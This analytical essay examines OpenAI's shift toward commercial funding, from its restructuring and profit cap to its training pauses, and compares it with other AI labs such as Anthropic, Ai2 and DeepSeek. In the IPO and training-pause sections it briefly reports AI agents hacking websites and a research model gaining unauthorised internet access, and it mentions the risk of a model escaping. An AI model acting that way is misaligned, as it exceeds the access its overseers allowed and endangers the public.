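Present demand became a strong force only with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released as a free service in November 2022. More than 300 million people used it every week by the end of 2024. In a May 2025 letter to employees, published in *Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025), Altman said that the company could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted, and that making its services widely available would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps trillions.

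In 2017 OpenAI's founders had worried about the cost of inventing AGI, but by 2025 a large part of the company's costs came from serving customers. A lab can avoid those costs by having fewer customers, so they are a weaker reason to commercialise than the cost of research. Altman answered that giving people useful tools is itself the mission. That belief is convenient for a company that sells ChatGPT, but its hundreds of millions of free users suggest that the benefit is real.

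### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would own shares and do charitable work in health care, education and science.

OpenAI gave two main reasons for wanting to change its structure. Other companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, which it said showed "what it will really take" to continue its mission, and investors offering money on that scale wanted ordinary shares. It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission, although the structure had been designed in 2019 to impose that limit.

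Axios' *OpenAI scuttles for-profit transformation* (2025) dates Altman's interest in a new structure to his brief dismissal in November 2023, and also mentions the soaring cost of ChatGPT. The dismissal makes it harder to explain the plan by cost alone, because it gave both Altman and the investors a reason to weaken the nonprofit that was unrelated to computing costs. Costs, competition and investors' demands all grew during 2024, so we cannot tell from the timing which of them led to the plan.

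The plan met resistance from outside. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request in March 2025 to block it while his lawsuit continued, because whether his donations had created a charitable trust "remains a toss-up". She offered a faster trial on that question. On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

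Those two officials ultimately obtained 20 concessions, which Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares with the original plan and the structure it was meant to replace:

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and can overrule safety and security decisions |
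| Priority of the mission | Above profit | Balanced against profit at best | Above profit in safety and security decisions only |
| Special authority over AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Charter's promise to stop competing and assist a safer rival | Yes | Not by default | Yes, though not in the company's certificate of incorporation |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

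Not For Private Gain campaigned against the restructuring and still thinks the outcome conflicts with OpenAI's charitable purpose, but calls it a substantial improvement on the plan. Its praise is useful evidence because it had little reason to flatter OpenAI.

The new controls have weak points. Other shareholders can dismiss the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The attorneys general could fail to use their new access, which includes meetings with senior executives at least once a quarter and 21 days' notice before any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights.

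None of the four causes explains the reversal. Between December and May, officials with power over charitable assets took an interest in OpenAI, but its costs did not fall, its rivals did not slow down, and people still expected AI to be valuable. The officials had this power only because OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, so the decision of 2015 still limited what it could do ten years later.

### Why the profit cap disappeared

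Altman told employees in May 2025 that the profit cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did in "a world of many great AGI companies". Of the reasons OpenAI has published, this one depends most directly on rivalry.

His argument is plausible but incomplete. A single lab that controlled AGI might collect a large share of the world's income, and a cap would send most of that to the nonprofit. If many labs compete, each will probably earn less, and fewer investors will reach their caps.

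But a cap that investors never reach costs them nothing, so this argument gives them no reason to want it removed. They would want that only if they thought OpenAI might become enormously profitable despite its rivals. Altman could have made a better case by pointing to competition for money and staff. Anthropic and xAI were already public benefit corporations, and investors who could buy uncapped shares in them would want a discount on capped shares in OpenAI.

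The nonprofit received a larger ordinary stake in exchange. Suppose the capped claims of investors and employees add up to *C*, and OpenAI eventually earns *V* for its owners. Leaving aside its small existing stake, the nonprofit would have received *V* − *C* under the old rule if *V* was above *C*, and nothing otherwise. With 26% of the shares, it receives 0.26*V*. The old rule is better for the nonprofit when *V* is greater than *C*/0.74, or about 1.35*C*.

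For example, if the caps totalled $1 trillion and OpenAI earned $500 billion, the nonprofit would now get $130 billion instead of nothing. If OpenAI earned $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion. The nonprofit therefore does better if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but much worse if OpenAI is the extraordinary success the caps were meant for.

Outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers because OpenAI has not published the details of its caps. The nonprofit also has a warrant, which gives it the right to additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. This would offset some of the loss in the extraordinary case. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant also gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed where the public might need caution.

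In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) presented the exchange as a clear gain when it took effect in October. Taylor wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and it promised $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against AI's risks. Getting money early has real advantages for a charity, but investors also got rid of the cap when they were more hopeful than ever about profits.

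### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

Musk asked the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury unanimously rejected his claims because he had sued after the three-year limit. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's advisory verdict and dismissed the claims as untimely (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

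The jury therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman broke a promise to keep OpenAI a charity, or whether they unjustly enriched themselves. The verdict doesn't show that OpenAI became a company for good reasons, or that Musk proved his case but lost on a technicality. The trial mainly helps explain OpenAI's changes by making evidence public.

### A rich foundation that has given little

The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By the end of the year it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, which made it the largest American charity by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, or 0.025% of its year-end assets.

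The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so it is exempt from the American rule that private foundations spend roughly 5% of their assets each year. Under that rule it would have had to spend more than $8 billion, though this is an unfair benchmark for 2025 because the Foundation had its new stake for only two months of that year. Its giving has since grown. 凤凰网 reported that it approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to early December 2026 and paid out several hundred million. The approved grants still equal only 0.6% of its stake.

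The holding's larger effect may be on the Foundation's judgement. If OpenAI's value rises by 1%, the Foundation's shares gain $1.4 billion, more than all the grants it approved in those eight months. Taylor wrote that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more money the nonprofit will have for philanthropy. Directors who want to cure diseases therefore have a strong charitable reason to want higher profits, even if they own no shares themselves. Before 2025, the nonprofit would have gained mainly from profits above the caps, which were a remote prospect. It now gains from every increase in OpenAI's value, so the reorganisation that preserved its control also gave it a much stronger interest in revenue.

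### The delayed listing and the training pauses

OpenAI has recently made some decisions against its immediate commercial interest. In September 2026 Altman ruled out a stock market listing that year, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of recent safety concerns (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). AI agents had recently hacked websites, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about both Anthropic and OpenAI. Altman said he was happy to deal with safety "as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

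He also defended the structure that OpenAI had tried to escape less than two years earlier. He said the company had put up with the structure's complications because it needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. Ma noted that the New York Times had reported in June, before most of these events, that OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027. A major consideration then was the listing of Musk's SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled. The safety reasons cannot explain all of the delay, because OpenAI was leaning towards it before they arose, but they may have turned a likely postponement into a firm one.

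Rivalry does not seem to have pushed OpenAI either to go ahead or to wait. OpenAI let Anthropic go first, in November, and Anthropic raised a record sum. But a delay of a few months does fairly little harm to a company that can still raise money privately, so this is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if waiting became more harmful.

The pauses in training are better evidence, because they interrupted the work itself. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November.

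Brockman expected OpenAI to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. That is about $137 million a day, as much cash as donors gave the nonprofit in its entire history, or $1.5 billion over eleven days. The pause must have cost far less than that, because OpenAI kept serving customers and could use many of the computers for other work. But it gave competitors eleven days to catch up when OpenAI was already behind Anthropic in revenue.

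Commercial pressure did not settle every decision, or OpenAI would have fixed the leak while the training continued. But the pause lasted only eleven days, and OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since a model that escaped and caused damage could lead to lawsuits and new laws.

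## AI labs that refused, delayed or embraced commercial income

Other AI labs have turned investors away, delayed selling anything, or taken investors' money from their first year. They offer a comparison with OpenAI, whose history cannot show what would have happened if its founders had turned investors away in 2019. The labs differ in where their money comes from, how much they spend, how far their models trail the best ones, and which commercial steps they have taken.

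### Two nonprofits that stopped competing

EleutherAI exists partly because OpenAI went commercial. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 without its source code, and Stella Biderman and other volunteers on the chat platform Discord responded by building an open alternative, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. In February 2022 they released GPT-NeoX-20B, then the largest model of its kind that anyone could download, with about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3.

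A prominent venture capitalist later promised to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, more than 30 times its annual budget, if it gave up its nonprofit status. Biderman, who runs the organisation, said no. "If making a lot of money was my goal, that would be easy," she told the Chronicle.

EleutherAI's research was cheap and it had no urgent need for investors, but it still received the offer, presumably because the investor expected AI to be worth a great deal. So the expected value of AI can put a lab under commercial pressure even when its costs are low. However, Biderman could refuse without giving up any of EleutherAI's work, which fits the explanation that labs turn to commercial income to cover their costs.

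The $100 million Biderman turned down would not have been enough to compete at the frontier. Anthropic now spends slightly more than that on computing every day. The account of the offer is also Biderman's own, and the offer was a promise to raise the money, not money already available. Her refusal is still a better example of restraint than Salk's vaccine, because she had a real choice.

EleutherAI now studies how AI systems make decisions, maintains training datasets and works on policy, with the help of hundreds of volunteers. It left building the largest open models to groups with bigger budgets, partly because of the cost and partly because those groups were now doing the job it had set itself.

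Its refusal has not made fundraising easy. Foundations keep asking Biderman how they can know she won't "pull an OpenAI". If donors hold back because OpenAI converted, that decision has widened the funding gap for later nonprofits.

**Ai2** is a closer match for OpenAI. Paul Allen founded it a year earlier, with a similar mission and comparable funding, including a gift of $125 million. It was also at the frontier for a while. In early 2018, Ai2 and the University of Washington published ELMo, a language model that beat the previous best results on six standard tests. Its developers could train it in about two weeks on three ordinary graphics cards.

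Costs then rose far beyond Ai2's budget, and it fell behind but remained a nonprofit. The technology had the same potential value for both labs, so that value cannot explain why only OpenAI took investors. But OpenAI's founders wanted to build AGI first, and Ai2's had no comparable plan.

Ted Schmitt of Ai2 told the Chronicle that companies will do some things anyway, so the institute looks for gaps they won't fill. Its tools include Skylight, which detects illegal fishing, and EarthRanger, which tracks wildlife. It still develops language models, and in November 2025 it released Olmo 3, whose larger version has 32 billion parameters, along with the training data and code.

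In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation awarded Ai2 $75 million and Nvidia awarded it $77 million for a five-year project to build open models for science. Together the awards come to about $30 million a year, roughly what OpenAI expected to spend on computing every five hours in 2026. Nvidia receives no shares in Ai2 for its contribution, but the funding makes Ai2, a nonprofit, partly dependent on a company that profits from AI.

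Ai2 has also let commercial work move into separate companies. Apple bought Xnor.ai, a start-up that grew out of the institute, in 2020 for a reported $200 million. Researchers who wanted to make money could do so without changing Ai2 itself. This option would have been less useful at OpenAI, where the potentially lucrative work was the same work its mission called for.

### A model paid for by Swiss taxpayers

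Public funding can also let a lab avoid investors. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model trained on a public supercomputer. They published its training data and methods, and designed it to cover more than 1,000 languages.

The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six, a common rule for estimating training computation, gives about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released two and a half years earlier, is roughly three times as high.

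The main training run took about six million processor-hours. At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, that would cost $12–18 million, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. Switzerland could have afforded more, but its researchers wanted a transparent model that complied with Swiss and European law, and they didn't need to outperform OpenAI to build one.

Apertus shows that a government can pay for a useful model well behind the frontier. The universities behind it had no shares to sell and no plan to become a company, so it is not evidence that a mission-driven nonprofit can resist commercial pressure. Even so, the telecoms company Swisscom charges its business customers for access to the model.

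### Labs that could afford to wait

DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence help test whether a lab near the frontier must sell products or take outside investors. Both were founded as companies, so they cannot show whether a nonprofit would resist the pressure to monetise.

**DeepSeek** grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, which paid for its research. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2023 that venture capitalists were a poor match for a lab that put research first, because they want products quickly so that they can cash out. A year later he said that DeepSeek's problem was American restrictions on exporting advanced chips, and had never been money.

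In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as a model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. DeepSeek had come within months of the frontier without outside shareholders. It let anyone download R1 and charged very little to run it.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost more than $1 billion. DeepSeek avoided commercial pressure from investors because its backer, High-Flyer, could pay with trading profits. Few nonprofits can copy this arrangement. DeepSeek also saved money by following the leading labs.

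**Safe Superintelligence** (SSI) has investors but sells nothing. Ilya Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. SSI describes its only product as a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and claims that its business model keeps its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

Investors' money insulates SSI from commercial pressure. SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and had raised $7 billion in total before Nvidia invested in July 2026, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). The article also cites press reports that Nvidia invested a further $5 billion. At the time, SSI had no revenue, a valuation of $32 billion and no plans to sell anything soon, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026).

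SSI has no customers, so its investors are paying for a distant payoff, as OpenAI's did in 2019. If Nvidia did invest $5 billion, wants an expected return of 20% a year over five years and sees a 10% chance of success, its stake must be worth about $124 billion at the end of that period if SSI succeeds. SSI has put off commercial pressure from customers by taking money from investors who expect very large returns.

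Delaying a product also saves the money a lab would spend on running it for customers. Sutskever said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025 that other labs use much of their computing to serve customers, so SSI was closer to them in computing for research than its fundraising suggested. Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic support him, since they put serving customers at about 40% of its 2025 spending on computing.

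The timing of the Nvidia deal fits the cost explanation quite well. SSI said that its research had become "worth scaling" and that the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that SSI might soon reveal a product. If SSI starts selling shortly after its costs jump, it will have followed the same sequence as OpenAI, which took investors in 2019 and launched a product in 2020.

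Nothing in SSI's structure would stop it from seeking commercial income. Gioino (2026) notes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that neither Sutskever nor Mira Murati, another former OpenAI leader who founded a lab, adopted mission guardians who could override investors. How long SSI holds off depends on its founders and on how long its backers will wait.

### Why Anthropic sells its models

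Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Some of her sources said personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part. Anthropic formed a safety team before it had a product.

Jesse Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's founders could have chosen a nonprofit but deliberately did not, whereas OpenAI's need for money limited how it could change. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's first charter committed it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's improvement. That purpose requires Anthropic to build AI itself, while OpenAI's nonprofit could serve its purpose by funding other people's research.

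Some people who would otherwise have donated to Anthropic evidently preferred to invest in it. Its first investment round raised $124 million in May 2021, nearly as much as OpenAI received in cash donations in its whole time as a nonprofit. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and long-standing donor to AI safety research, led the round. Omidyar Network, which gives grants to EleutherAI, later bought a stake in Anthropic with the stated aim of maintaining the company's ethical commitments.

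In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic argued that it needed frontier models because some dangers appear only in very capable models and some safety methods work only on large ones. Researchers without such models, it said, may study the wrong problems. Anthropic acknowledged that this work could speed up AI development. Its argument has since weakened because researchers can now study capable open models.

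Anthropic also wants to influence its competitors. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was trying to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful lab can succeed commercially. On this theory, profit is part of the demonstration, because rivals would have little reason to copy a careful lab that went bankrupt.

Some safety researchers think the theory has failed. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the lab most likely "to get everyone killed". His account of other people's opinions is little evidence of Anthropic's effect on its rivals, but it counts against the idea that Anthropic has kept the trust of the people it meant to help as it succeeded commercially.

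Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the company faced enormous commercial pressure and made its position harder by doing more safety work than its competitors. He had written to staff in July 2025 about taking money from Gulf states, in a message that Wired obtained. He said that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that capital, and that refusing to let any bad person benefit from its success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic two months later.

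The message is strong evidence for the cost explanation because Amodei was writing privately about a deal he disliked, and he gave staying at the frontier as his reason for it.

### Money that Anthropic turned down

Anthropic has also made decisions that cost it income. It finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up a race between AI labs. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic opened Claude to customers the following March. Anthropic may have given up the chance to release the first popular chatbot, though nobody could have known how popular ChatGPT would be.

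In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Its sales were then running at about $5 billion a year. The decision also helped Anthropic commercially by making it harder for Chinese competitors to learn from Claude.

Anthropic's best-known refusal came in its dispute with the Pentagon. The US government wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in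 September, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, but the label put much more revenue at risk because other customers might have left too. Anthropic still warns investors in its prospectus that some customers may delay or cancel purchases. Any such losses have not been visible in its total sales, and it reports that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 12 times that of a year earlier. The dispute may have attracted users, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart within days. But Anthropic's leaders could not count on this when they refused.

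In a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, Andrew Goldblatt of UCLA argues that OpenAI, which had the more elaborate mission controls, did not visibly resist the government's demands, while Anthropic resisted because its leader was willing to risk the business. He attributes the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form". OpenAI said its own agreement with the Pentagon contained similar limits, so the contrast may be smaller than it looks.

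Goldblatt also separates a leader's convictions from the company's structure a little too sharply. Amodei could take that risk partly because Anthropic's investors could not easily replace him. An ordinary board might have overruled or fired a chief executive with the same beliefs.

Anthropic has been less willing to give up its place at the frontier. Under its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause alone, and Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Time that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone. Mowshowitz likewise interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would support an industry-wide slowdown but will not slow down by itself.

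Anthropic has given up particular customers and uses, but it accepted Gulf money and loosened its own pause rule when refusing might have left it behind its rivals. Rivalry explains this pattern better than greed, since leaders who wanted only money would probably have signed the Pentagon's terms. However, a profit-seeking firm with a reputation to protect might have behaved in much the same way, because a company takes more care to avoid losing its whole business than to avoid losing one contract.

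### The stock market listing

Anthropic's November 2026 listing and the related share sales raised about $117 billion, considerably more than the headline figure of $81.3 billion. According to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026), the company expected to keep about $78.8 billion of the $81.3 billion after costs, and sold another $26.0 billion of shares privately. Anthropic (2026) then announced that the banks had bought all 147 million extra shares available to them at $83 each.

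Existing shareholders sold only about 2% of the shares in the offering, so nearly all the money went to Anthropic rather than to them. The listing also created a market where early investors and staff could sell their shares later. With the $131 billion it already held, Anthropic could cover a little more than a quarter of its long-term commitments, most of them for computing.

The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. The company's value had already slipped from about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day to near $1 trillion by November 28, as Nolan reported. If it reached $1 trillion, an employee whose shares were worth $5 million on the first evening would have lost more than $2 million. More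 than 5,000 employees can now see each day, through the share price, how investors judge the company's decisions.

Anthropic's founders have promised to donate 80% of their wealth, and the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, Ortutay reported. At a market value of $1 trillion, the fund's shares would be worth at least $50 billion. These pledges weaken the founders' personal temptation to seek profit, although they would still keep a fortune. The pledges also give people who care about charity a reason to want a higher share price, as the OpenAI Foundation's stake does.

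In its prospectus, Anthropic gives competition as a reason to move quickly. According to Mowshowitz, the company's central plan is to have AI speed up AI research, and it expects to lose to its competitors if it fails. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that autonomously build more powerful AI.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

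Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Its leaders then spent years seeking more independence from Google through a separate legal structure, like those some nonprofits use, because they believed that no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks that year.

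DeepMind had little bargaining power. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. DeepMind could not leave without another source of money on that scale.

DeepMind needed Google's money, but cost does not explain why Google refused to give up control, since Google was extremely rich. It presumably kept control because it expected DeepMind's research to be valuable and did not want to pay for something it might not own. The value of AI therefore influenced DeepMind through its owner, even though the lab's leaders wanted less commercial control.

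Competition later pulled DeepMind further into Google's business. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, to form Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that the lab had made it harder for researchers to publish work that might help competitors.

### Who stayed at the frontier

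| Lab | Main source of money | Scale of spending | Distance from the frontier | Commercial steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Grants | Under $3 million a year | Far behind | Refused investors |
| Ai2 | Paul Allen's gifts, public and corporate grants | One award pays about $30 million a year | Behind since about 2018 | Start-ups leave the institute |
| Apertus | Swiss public money | Perhaps $12–18 million for the main training run | More than two years behind at release | A partner offers access to businesses |
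| DeepSeek, to January 2025 | A hedge fund | Servers costing over $1 billion, on one estimate | Months behind | Charged for access |
| Safe Superintelligence | Investors | Has raised $7–12 billion | Unknown, with no public model by July 2026 | Sold shares |
| DeepMind, to 2021 | Google | Lost £477 million in 2019 | At the frontier | Sold itself to Google |
| Anthropic | Investors and customers | $17.5 billion in one quarter of 2026 | At the frontier | Charges for access, pays staff in shares, listed on the stock market |

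Anthropic is nearly level with OpenAI. According to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the two companies' best models scored the same on one broad index of ability in November 2026, and Anthropic's led by three points on another.

The three noncommercial projects, EleutherAI, Ai2 and Apertus, are all well behind the frontier, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have investors or a rich parent company. This fits the cost and rivalry explanation, but six labs is a very small sample. If three of the six were placed at the frontier at random, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that they would be the three commercial labs. The six labs are also not a random sample, and other examples could change the conclusion.

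A bigger problem with comparing the labs is that they chose their own paths. People who want to build the most powerful AI tend to look for investors, while people who want to track wildlife or publish training data need them less. The founders' ambitions could therefore explain both the money and the position at the frontier. Ai2's history is better evidence than a simple count of labs, because Ai2 was at the frontier when training a leading model took three graphics cards and fell behind when the cost rose.

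Investor funding is not enough to keep a lab at the frontier. Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation that Mustafa Suleyman co-founded after leaving Google, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to compete with ChatGPT. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses.

The most useful comparison would be with a lab that wanted to lead the field, refused all investors and received several billion dollars a year from donors or a government. DeepSeek had patient funding but also a profitable owner, and Switzerland had public funding but did not try to lead. OpenAI came closest until 2019, when it had the ambition but not that level of funding.
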